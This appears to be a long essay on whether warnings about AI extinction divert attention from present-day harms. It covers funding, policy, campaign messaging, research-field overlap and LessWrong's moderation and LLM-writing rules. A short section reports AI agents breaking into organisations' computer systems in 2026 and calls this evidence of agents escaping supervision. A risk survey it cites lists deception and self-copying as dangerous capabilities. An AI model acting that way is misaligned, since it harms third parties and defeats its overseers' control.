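Grunewald looked at funding from two large backers of AI ethics, the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year over the same period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present-day harms, without giving a timeline.

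These figures rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in funding. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions probably predated the spring of 2023. The grants might also have been larger if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald said slower or milder damage was still possible, and his comparison ends in 2023.

Warnings of catastrophe probably divert little private funding from present harms, because the two kinds of work largely have different donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations pay for much of the work on bias, while the largest donor for work on catastrophic risk has been Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy could double its spending on extinction risk without reducing the Algorithmic Justice League's funding. Diversion is a greater concern when both kinds of work share a budget, such as government research grants or a company's team for testing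 its models, because funding one project more directly leaves less for another.

The next big change may come from individual donors. In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on AI politics, Anton Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies sell shares to the public, and some to spend the money on AI safety policy. Their donations would be new money, so they wouldn't directly reduce anyone's grant, but they could change which bills reach a vote. Leicht himself worries that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive the money, and that spending too much of it too visibly would provoke a backlash against the whole subject.

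### What governments do

The strongest institutional example for the distraction argument is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, complained that the summit's idea of safety ignored systems that had wrongly cut off people's state benefits or mistranslated refugees' testimony. This was slightly too strong, because one of the four round tables on risks covered democracy, human rights and fairness, though the other three dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers replied that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, just as they are better placed to deal with litter than with climate change.

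Ahmed, who had studied the growth of AI safety with colleagues at Princeton since 2022, also described a slower kind of influence. Many newcomers to the field have no connection with effective altruism or fears for the distant future, but they still have to go through training programmes, jobs and networks that people with those concerns set up. These institutions could shape what a generation of researchers and advisers works on without changing anybody's opinion of fraud, so a survey of the public would not detect their influence.

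Present-day harms seem to have fared better in policymaking. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed a few days before the summit covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, though introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time.

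*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* uses similar examples to test the claim that fear of extinction steers companies and politicians away from present-day harms:

- Technology executives are prominent in discussions of AI policy, but they are far from the only voices. Executives in tobacco and energy dominated the debates about their own industries, usually by playing the danger down, so wealth and existing power probably explain this prominence better than talk of extinction does.
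- There is little sign that companies keep the public's eyes on the future. When Google's image generator produced its inaccurate historical pictures in 2024, the chief executive called them unacceptable and the company withdrew the feature. That year, whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators, which is an odd way to spread alarm.
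- In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Even if fear of extinction did have these effects, the paper continues, they might not amount to distraction, because a rule for today's systems can also make future ones safer. It concedes some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want to spend money on removing prejudice and abuse from training data, while someone worried about a rogue AI might think that would achieve nothing.

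The Californian example is the most useful, because both kinds of bill reached the same governor in the same year and those on present-day harms did better. But a writer with the opposite view could choose different examples, such as the British institute's decision to drop bias as a topic in 2025. Even that example does not fit the distraction argument well, since the institute turned mainly towards crime and national security. Much of the paper's evidence on public interest and funding comes from Grunewald, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

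When Hoes and Gilardi's results came out, Narayanan, a well-known critic, said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individuals' opinions separately from lobbying groups' influence on policy, and thought the feared distraction had not happened in either. In his view, the safety and ethics groups had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate. This is more persuasive from him than it would be from someone who fears extinction, but his claim about policy is still an observer's judgement rather than a measurement.

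In one case, warnings of catastrophe may have helped efforts to address present harms. After the pause letter in 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version, although they doubted the pause letter's claims about extinction. Their letter may have sped up the EU's AI Act, which deals largely with harms from systems already in use. The effect is uncertain because the Act was well advanced by then.

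*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber-attacks and child sexual exploitation. The same article argues that the usual choice between prioritising extinction and prioritising immediate harm overlooks poorer countries, whichever is chosen. It mentions Kenya, where organised misinformation was a serious problem before today's chatbots existed.

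A trade-off can also arise when legislators draft a law. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, presented a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, it would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and give more money to the government centre that sets standards for AI. In exchange, the industry would get a ban on many state AI laws, which it has long asked for. If the ban covered a state's rules on hiring software, job applicants would lose protection as part of a deal to reduce catastrophic risk. This could happen even if every legislator cared as much about bias as before.

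### A test of campaign messages

Some people who fear extinction from AI have concluded that they should talk about it less. Trippenbach and colleagues make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They write as members of the AI safety community who were moved to act by warnings of mortal danger, and they want to mobilise other people. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

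In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. A message picked as most compelling as often as least compelling would score zero. Participants had to choose between messages, which ordinary ratings don't require, so this method is closer to a real contest for attention than Hoes and Gilardi's test.

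Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it reached fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children were the most consistent, since all three did well. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can change a theme's score a lot.

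Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Their method can't show that, because it only ranks messages against each other. If all six themes persuaded people to sign a petition, one would still come last. Participants in the test also didn't have to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. The winning theme might therefore produce less action than its score suggests, and children's safety might be the better choice for a campaign.

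They also predicted that most people would notice a blunt message about extinction but soon dismiss it, since reminders of death make people defensive. The reaction to Coxon ten months later is evidence against this. Voters' interest in AI jumped and, according to Mowshowitz, members of Congress crowded into a meeting to ask Nate Soares of MIRI how much time was left. Shor's figures fit the ranking better, since job losses still worried more people than extinction did.

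Talking about jobs to win support for rules against catastrophe can be dishonest. Campaigners who care about both issues can do it openly, but those who bring up job losses only to win support will probably lose interest in the redundant workers once the rules have passed. The workers' representatives have good reason to suspect this.

### Allies with different aims

The message test is part of a wider argument over strategy. For years AI safety advocates mostly tried to persuade executives and officials in private, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". That article, from late 2025, describes activists who would rather copy the climate movement, which links damage that people can already see to dangers decades away. In April 2026, the same news site's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blamed the movement's weakness on its insularity,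 including its reliance on long blog posts, closed meetings and the belief that a small group of very clever people could save the world. The article argued that the movement's members may have to give up some control over its message to gain wider support.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees a similar insularity in plans for developing AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he objects to the idea that well-meaning companies should build dangerous AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. He thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one.

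Parents, trade unions and people who live near data centres are the obvious allies for safety groups. A safety group might join residents who oppose a new data centre because of its noise and its effect on their electricity bills. If the company then builds it 200 miles away, the residents have won but the risk of catastrophe is unchanged. A union might settle for a promise that current staff will keep their jobs, and parents for age checks on chatbots. The safety group could abandon its allies just as easily, by accepting a law that requires tests for bioweapons but allows the data centre.

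Such an alliance is most likely to last where its members want the same measure for different reasons. Making companies liable for the harm their AI systems cause would suit both parents and people who fear catastrophe. Some people who fear catastrophe also say that halting the development of more powerful AI would benefit their allies by protecting jobs and limiting fraud. But someone who objects only to biased software might be content for companies to build a superintelligence, provided it treated everyone fairly.

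Other objections concern mass movements themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the dial of progress* wrote that they are hard to aim, that preventing catastrophe probably needs some very specific policies, and that political polarisation would make sensible discussion harder. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, adds that the right policies keep changing. A mass movement can't change its demands as quickly as researchers can change their advice. For example, a campaign might spend two years teaching its supporters to demand limits on the computing power used to train models, only for the main danger to shift to the computing power used to run them.

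A movement is also held responsible for what its members do. OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown in late 2025 after an alleged threat from an activist, and the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI both had to issue statements condemning violence.

A movement's allies can also drive away potential supporters. A reader of Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement would not influence a right-wing administration. He thought both mass unemployment and extinction could alarm the populist right, as long as campaigners described them in that audience's terms and did not present AI as another left-wing cause. There is an audience for this message, since Texas Public Radio reports that part of Donald Trump's base distrusts the large AI companies he has sided with. But a campaign that left out bias to please those voters would neglect one present-day harm to focus on another.

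Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, proposes that different safety groups should make different alliances. One could appeal to politicians who are tough on crime and security, another could work with unions on labour policy, and neither would have to endorse the other's programme. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly told Albergotti in 2024 that people worried about deepfakes should simply talk about deepfakes. This seems the most practical approach, because it lets a union and a national security adviser support the same auditing law without agreeing on why. Someone would still have to check that the separate deals don't undo each other.

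### What would count as distraction in an institution

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards its effect on political agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. Answering that question requires deciding what to count. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in one year, 20 of them about bias, and 300 the next year, 30 of them about bias. People who deny that there is any distraction can point to the ten additional stories about bias, while people who allege it can point to the fall in their share from 20% to 10%.

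The argument depends on how many stories about bias the paper would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction, and neither figure quite measures that. Coxon's resignation offers a reasonable way to estimate the number, because the resignation was sudden and had little to do with bias. Researchers could count stories about biased software, committee hearings on fraud, and grants to groups that work on either, for a year before and after September 2026. They would then need to compare these counts with counts for subjects that the resignation should not have affected, such as broadband prices.

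So far, only individuals have been the subject of serious tests of whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Brief warnings of extinction do not seem to make people care less about present-day harms. For newsrooms, funders and governments, there are examples on both sides but too little data to say which are typical.

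## How separate the two research fields are in practice

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people who study bias and people who study extinction to publish in the same places. That would be a small change if the two groups already work together. Two pairs of researchers have tried to find out whether they do, one by counting co-authorships and the other by looking at how papers in each field treat the other.

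### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in ethics or trustworthy AI. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

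Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics. The 609 papers (9.5%) that matched both counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller then labelled each author by combining the scores of that person's papers. To study collaboration, they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-authorship ties that join two people in the same field. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, while Dev and Ewa work on ethics. Ana, Ben and Carla have each written a paper with the other two, which makes three ties. Dev has written one paper with Ewa and another with Carla, which adds two more. Four of the five ties join people in the same field, so homophily is 80%.

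The share of ties that stay within a field is lower for each field alone. Three of the four ties that involve a safety researcher stay within safety (75%), and one of the two that involve an ethics researcher stays within ethics (50%). The tie between Carla and Dev lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the total.

Roytburg and Miller found homophily among researchers of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If the researchers had kept the same number of ties but chosen collaborators without regard to field, the overall figure would have been roughly 50%.

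Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements keep the fields apart: the distraction argument, and a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. Counts of co-authors can't test this explanation, and the fields' separate conferences, funders and university departments may matter as much. Roytburg and Miller presented their work at a 2026 conference meant to unite the fields, and noted that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

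### Authors who work in both fields

The 83.1% figure makes the fields look more separate than they are. Of the 4,564 authors, all of whom publish repeatedly on these subjects, 2,328 (51%) were mixed, meaning they had done at least some work that matched keywords from each list. One ethics paper among 20 safety papers is enough to count as mixed, but the result still doesn't fit well with the idea of two closed communities.

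Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted the mixed authors' ties. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, but the three homophily figures are exactly consistent with every tie joining people from just two groups, with no mixed group. They probably either left out the mixed authors' ties or assigned each mixed author to the nearer field.

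The choice can change the result completely. Suppose Carla has also published on ethics, which makes her mixed:

- If she still counts as a safety researcher, homophily is 80%.
- If her ties are left out, only the ties between Ana and Ben and between Dev and Ewa remain, and homophily is 100%.
- If mixed authors form a third group, only two of the five ties join people with the same label, and homophily is 40%.

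The labels also depend on the collaborations, which automatically raises homophily. If Ana and Ben have written only two papers, both together, they will always have the same label because it comes from those two papers. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but that doesn't remove the problem, because coauthors' real labels would still match more often than shuffled ones.

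The safety keywords are also very broad. They include "interpretability", "human feedback", "testing" and "validation", so many of the safety authors may never have written about extinction. The study partly measures the distance between engineers and people who study society, which is somewhat different from the distance between the two sides of the dispute over scope. Researchers usually write with people who share their speciality, so 83% might be normal, but the study doesn't compare this figure with those for other neighbouring subjects.

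Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. They looked at the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. For example, if Ana has written with Carla, Carla with Dev, and Dev with Ewa, then Ana is linked to Ewa through Carla and Dev. The 5% of authors with the most ties appeared in 88.1% of these chains.

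Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would be easy to break. But the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of the concentration comes from some researchers having far more co-authors than others. Removing the 200 best-connected authors lowered the share to 50.8% with the real labels and 47.5% with shuffled ones, so the links between safety and ethics were not especially fragile.

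They also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five ties could connect. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random, which is some evidence of separation. However, they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6% within safety, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to link to one another than to safety researchers.

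Safety may not be a single community either. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that AI safety looked "less like a unified field and more like a trading zone". It also found that the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular and that a small group of people with several affiliations held the network together.

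Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review), partly to avoid counting the same work twice. But a lot of safety research appears only as preprints or forum posts, and including it could change the result in either direction. Papers from a company whose staff write only with one another would make the fields look more separate, while a report by dozens of people from both fields would make them look closer.

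### Four ways of treating the other field

Researchers can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for this kind of contact in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The revised version of the paper, first released in March 2026, covers 3,555 papers. About half are the complete output of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The rest are safety papers, with 383 from their earlier review and about 1,400 from 35 organisations and individual researchers.

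They describe four ways a paper can deal with the tension between the fields. A language model scored each paper for engagement, meaning how directly the paper addresses that tension, and integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Confrontation is high on engagement only, coexistence is high on integration only, bridging is high on both, and disengagement is low on both.

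| Mode | What it involves | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Avoiding the other field's ideas | about 3,370 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field but keeping a separate agenda | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
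| Critical bridging | Setting out disagreements and looking for shared problems | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers fell under disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but the scores can't show that anyone refused. A paper on training an image classifier with wrongly labelled pictures has little reason to discuss AI ethics, so it would get a low score even if its writers weren't avoiding the subject.

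A separate count of references to the other field is easier to interpret. In that count, 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers mention the other field, but too superficially to count as engaged. Most researchers in both fields therefore seem to ignore the other one in print, though perhaps only because their subject doesn't require it.

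The scoring is fairly uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. This was a sensible way to catch human mistakes, but the higher figures no longer measure independent agreement between people and the model.

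A sample of 100 is also small for a group of more than 3,000 papers. Even if the model had scored all 100 correctly, it could plausibly have missed 3% of the whole group, or about 100 papers that engage with the other field, on top of the 163 it found. The share of disengaged papers would still be above 90%, but the numbers for the rare modes could change a lot.

Very few of these papers, 32 in all, are confrontational, and 26 of those come from the ethics side. Some argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems in use often lack, or that talk of future threats hides harm that is already happening. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without examining them. The papers show nothing like the two communities that Scott Aaronson said "despise each other". But peer reviewers tend to discourage insults, and the collection leaves out social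 media and forums such as LessWrong, where people argue more freely.

Papers that bridge the two fields often address whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. For example, a researcher might take a safety technique for training a model on human preferences and ask what to do when people's preferences conflict. None of the 59 bridging papers works on making models robust against attacks, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

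This gap could matter in practice because, as Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021, methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team measuring only toxic language and a team measuring only fairness would reach opposite conclusions about such a method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who cite the warning, recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards affect each other. That seems more useful than asking every paper to mention both fields, because most papers would have nothing to add.

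### What 272 experts worry about

A researcher who publishes only on fairness may still worry about bioweapons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts directly what concerned them. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

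Each expert chose the three risks, from a list of 24, that most worried them for the next five years. If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of experts would have picked each risk. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power got 23.5% and deliberate disinformation 22.1%. Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or self-copying, and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6%.

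This list mixes the concerns of the two fields. Disinformation is already a problem, the worst fears about dangerous capabilities concern future systems, and cyberattacks are both a present and a future risk. However, the totals can't show whether individual experts had mixed concerns. The list might look the same if half the panel had chosen only present-day harms and the other half only future catastrophes. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check which risks the same experts chose.

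The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. If governments and companies took no extra precautions, their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. With practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Environmental harm and unemployment are familiar concerns of AI ethics, yet the experts gave them about the same chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks.

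The experts didn't necessarily expect equally terrible results. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Unemployment could cost more than $100 billion without causing mass death or social collapse. Experts also rated severity only for risks in their own areas, so different people rated weapons and the environment. Specialists may think their own subject is especially dangerous.

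The survey is better evidence about the range of experts' concerns than about the size of each risk. As a group, the panel saw no need to choose between present and future harms. But its members volunteered and may have been more worried about AI than other experts are, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

### Break-ins that belong to both fields

In 2026, after the survey had ended, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems. This was a present-day harm and also the kind of behaviour safety researchers had predicted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a mild version of the same failure, in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase to work faster.

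The usual division doesn't fit the break-ins because it combines differences in timing, scale and what goes wrong. Biased hiring software does limited damage today while people remain in control of it, whereas a hostile superintelligence would do enormous damage in the future, after people had lost control. These cases differ in all three ways, so they are easy to treat as separate subjects. The break-ins resemble the hiring software in timing and scale, but what went wrong is closer to the fears about superintelligence.

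The two fields overlap here even if Melanie Mitchell is right that poor security was to blame, rather than an AI out of control. A company can supervise badly, and its agents can still do something nobody wanted. Safety researchers would want to know why the agents acted as they did and whether training could prevent it. Ethics researchers would ask who owes the victims compensation, and whether a company may expose outsiders to such risks without their consent. A full investigation would need to answer all these questions.

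Such a case is hard to place in the researchers' own categories. A thorough paper on the break-ins might match both "loss of control" on Roytburg and Miller's safety list and "data privacy" on their ethics list, so they would count it as mixed. Saeri and colleagues put cyberattacks under weapons when a person uses AI as a tool, but under dangerous capabilities when the same harm could also result from an accident or from an AI system's own aims. Investigators might therefore have to find the cause of an attack before classifying it.

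Research connecting the two fields rarely considers groups of AI agents. Only six of the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined closely discuss how several AI systems might fail together.

Most research is easier to classify than this, such as a study of wrongful arrests or one of how a superintelligence might hide its goals. But a forum that excluded present-day harms would have to decide whether its members could discuss the break-ins, which are among the best real evidence they have of how AI agents escape supervision.

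## How LessWrong decides what appears on the site

LessWrong's published rules do not exclude present-day harms. In a guide that the site's *Site Meta* page dates to 31 May 2019, the staff welcomed posts on practically any topic because they wanted members to share ideas without worrying about being off topic. They kept the right to remove spam, obviously criminal material and, "to a very limited degree", anything that seriously threatened the site's long-term values, mission and culture. A moderator expected to use that last power extremely rarely, and thought the team could usually leave such a post online but unlisted.

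This vague power is the closest thing in the rules to a ban on a subject. A moderator must approve a newcomer's post before anyone else can read it, but moderators usually reject posts for reasons other than their subject.

### The first post

LessWrong's then lead moderator, who goes by the username Ruby, described how the site reviews newcomers in *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, which was online by 18 May 2023. A moderator reads every new user's first post and first comment, and either approves each one or rejects it with feedback. The team usually monitors the next few submissions before fully trusting the user. Users with negative karma or several downvoted submissions in a row automatically return to moderator review.

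Ruby advised newcomers to state their main point early, respond to arguments members had already made, and write for LessWrong's readers instead of pasting in an essay from their own blog. A post that is weak in one respect can make up for it in another. He set a higher standard for posts about AI and warned that moderators might reject one that wasn't particularly valuable if its writer had made no clear effort to understand the site. In the *LessWrong FAQ* from June 2019, the staff also encourage new users to read for a while before posting.

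### Why screening tightened in April 2023

Moderators used to let many weak first posts through, sometimes with a downvote, and leave further judgment to other readers. That became harder in spring 2023. ChatGPT had brought AI to a mass audience, and in late March, a week after the pause letter, *Time* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs.

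By 4 April, the moderator Raemon had announced stricter screening in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. He wrote that many recent arrivals seemed to have come to discuss AI and had no particular commitment to the site's standards of reasoning. Starting within about a day, users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points to vote, and new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them.

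Ruby argued that month that the right standard depends on how many newcomers there are. Suppose established members write 50 posts a week and newcomers write 10, of which 8 are poor. If moderators approve everything, poor posts by newcomers make up about 13% of the total. If newcomers write 100 posts and 80 are poor, that share rises to 53%, although the newcomers are no worse on average. Moderators who want to keep the site recognisable then have to reject more posts, and because their judgement is imperfect, they will reject more good ones by mistake.

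The small team had a large volume of comments to review. A few weeks after the new screening began, a moderator estimated that they were rejecting about nine comments a day from newer users and approving two or three.

Raemon compared a first post to a university application, and listed subjects that would get much closer scrutiny:

- AI, simply because so many people were writing about it.
- A few philosophical ideas that seemed to attract anxious people, such as Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it.
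- Requests for help with depression, procrastination or mysterious illnesses, which had overwhelmed the community before.

The first item applies to hiring software as much as to superintelligence, so formally it gave present-day harms no special treatment. But the background reading that Raemon recommended was mostly about catastrophe, including an introduction to superintelligence and Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. He also wanted AI newcomers to know the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Someone who investigates biased software professionally may know none of this material and not need it for their work.

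He suggested that people whose posts on AI fell short should read for about 16 hours and think for another 4 before trying again. That is reasonable preparation for a post on whether a superintelligence would seek power, but someone writing about wrongful arrests would do better to spend the time reading court records.

Raemon also said that, since the Time essay, it had become common for newcomers to say that fear of AI was silly or that LessWrong was a doomsday cult. He thought this was an understandable first reaction, but the moderators had seen it many times, and anyone who wanted to stay had to address the arguments. A newcomer who dismisses extinction as a distraction from real harms would easily fall into this group. The moderators could reject such a newcomer's post for repeating an old complaint, even if its account of present-day harms was accurate.

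### Reasons for rejection and the public list

In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, online by 4 May 2023, Ruby set out the standard reasons for rejecting a post. One is "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", where "101-level" means introductory. Under this standard, the site accepts AI posts only if they meet "a pretty high bar", by reasoning well, making a new point, bringing new evidence or building on earlier discussion. Another reason is that the post "doesn't address or build upon relevant previous discussion" that much of the audience already knows.

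The other reasons include muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and not applying basic ideas about reasoning, such as expressing uncertainty in numbers. The shortest explanation, for hostile posts, is "Gratuitously Offensive. Yo, c'mon." Moderators often add a custom message or write one instead.

The only reason for rejection that uses the word "offtopic" covers essays that people copy from their own blogs without adapting them to LessWrong's readers or habits. LessWrong suggests adding an introduction that explains why those readers might be interested, or rewriting the essay to work out what is true rather than to persuade. The test is mainly about how an essay is written, so a campaigner's article could fail it whether the subject was biased software or human extinction.

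The rule about earlier discussion is less neutral in practice than it appears. LessWrong has years of argument about how a superintelligence might behave and much less about employment law, so a newcomer who writes about hiring software has fewer posts to build on. The rule's wording would let a sympathetic moderator count the lack of earlier discussion in the post's favour, since nearly everything in it would be new to the site, but it would also let an unsympathetic one decide that the post had too little to do with what readers cared about.

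Rejected posts and comments go on a public list, without the writer's username. Ruby created the list because he worried that if moderators approved poor work and let readers vote it down, many people would waste time on it and it would turn up in searches. He also worried that if moderators blocked it in private, nobody could catch their mistakes. People who disagree with a decision can message the team, raise it in a monthly discussion thread or write a post about it. Ruby promised to listen to them, but he didn't promise to change the decision.

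LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, which lists rejected posts, gives some idea of how moderators apply the rules. Of ten posts rejected around mid-2025, seven broke the rule against work written or heavily assisted by a language model. The moderators suspected machine writing in an eighth and found the other two too hard to evaluate. Several were grand theories of AI or consciousness, one proposed a new economic system, and none was mainly about bias, surveillance or fraud. Ten posts are too few to show how moderators usually treat those subjects, but they do show that moderators rejected some posts even though they were about AI.

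The log also lets readers find doubtful decisions and ask about them. One rejected comment came from someone who had taught a course on AI safety at Princeton and was offering the reading list and slides. The moderators gave no reason in the log. They may have made a mistake, or known something that the short comment did not show.

### Text written by language models

By 2025, a chatbot could write a long post in seconds, so new users no longer needed to spend much time on one. That March, the moderators responded with *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (LLM stands for large language model). Members could use AI as an assistant, but they had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the result, spend at least one minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of a chatbot. They could also put labelled AI text in a collapsible section, or quote it to discuss it.

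An AI agent could help write a post, but only with a human who put in real work and took responsibility. The moderators made one exception. An agent could post alone if it had little-known information and good reason to believe that this information would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future, even if somebody wanted it kept secret.

The moderators replaced most of the site's LLM policy in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They admitted that the old rule on style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. The new policy requires "LLM output" to go in a marked block that names the model.

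| Counts as LLM output | Does not count |
| --- | --- |
| Text written entirely by a model | Human text that a model has lightly edited |
| Human text that a model has substantially edited | Human text with facts or arguments found with a model's help, if the wording is the writer's own |
| A model's text that a human has edited | Computer code |

A program now checks posts by both new and established users, and rejects those that score above a threshold for AI writing outside the blocks. The moderators also lowered the threshold. A note they added to the 2025 policy bars first-time writers from including any AI text. People who aren't fluent in English can write in their own language and ask a model for a direct translation.

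The main justification is that readers want to know what the writer thinks. If someone asks why a writer is so confident about a claim, it doesn't help to hear that a chatbot wrote the sentence and the writer doesn't believe it. Even a model that is only correcting the prose can change the meaning by adding a qualification or replacing a word, and the writer may not notice.

Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, objected that the policy treated very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model rewrite it as prose in his own style, and edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as LLM output, and many readers would take the label as a sign to skip them. He suggested letting writers say how much help they had used, on a scale, or declare that they stood by every word.

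Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even many users with high karma got it wrong. Another member's experience supports his view a little. That member had defended the same method and used it to finish two thirds of a long series, but later found the transcripts "basically useless" and rewrote the posts by hand. He mostly blamed his own dictation, which had left out too much for other readers to follow.

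Nanda's own posts turned out to be acceptable. All four that he named scored zero on the site's detector, and Habryka said that light editing after dictation did not need a label. This still supported Nanda's complaint, since an experienced writer had read the policy carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. The moderators define "substantially" edited only by saying that they will know it when they see it. Habryka later explained more clearly that suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several in a row is heavy editing.

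Other members pointed out that people who write well with AI rarely produce separate human and machine passages, so the blocks don't suit their work. One argued that honest writers would obey the rule while less scrupulous ones would ignore it and post more. But the 2026 policy is more permissive than the old one for anyone willing to use the blocks. Raemon thought his colleagues weren't worried enough, and wanted AI text to look like a quotation so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake it for the writer's own words.

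None of this depends on a post's subject, but it may affect some subjects more than others. Someone who writes for a living or already knows the site's style can write a post without a chatbot more easily than a warehouse worker who wants to describe the software that monitors him.

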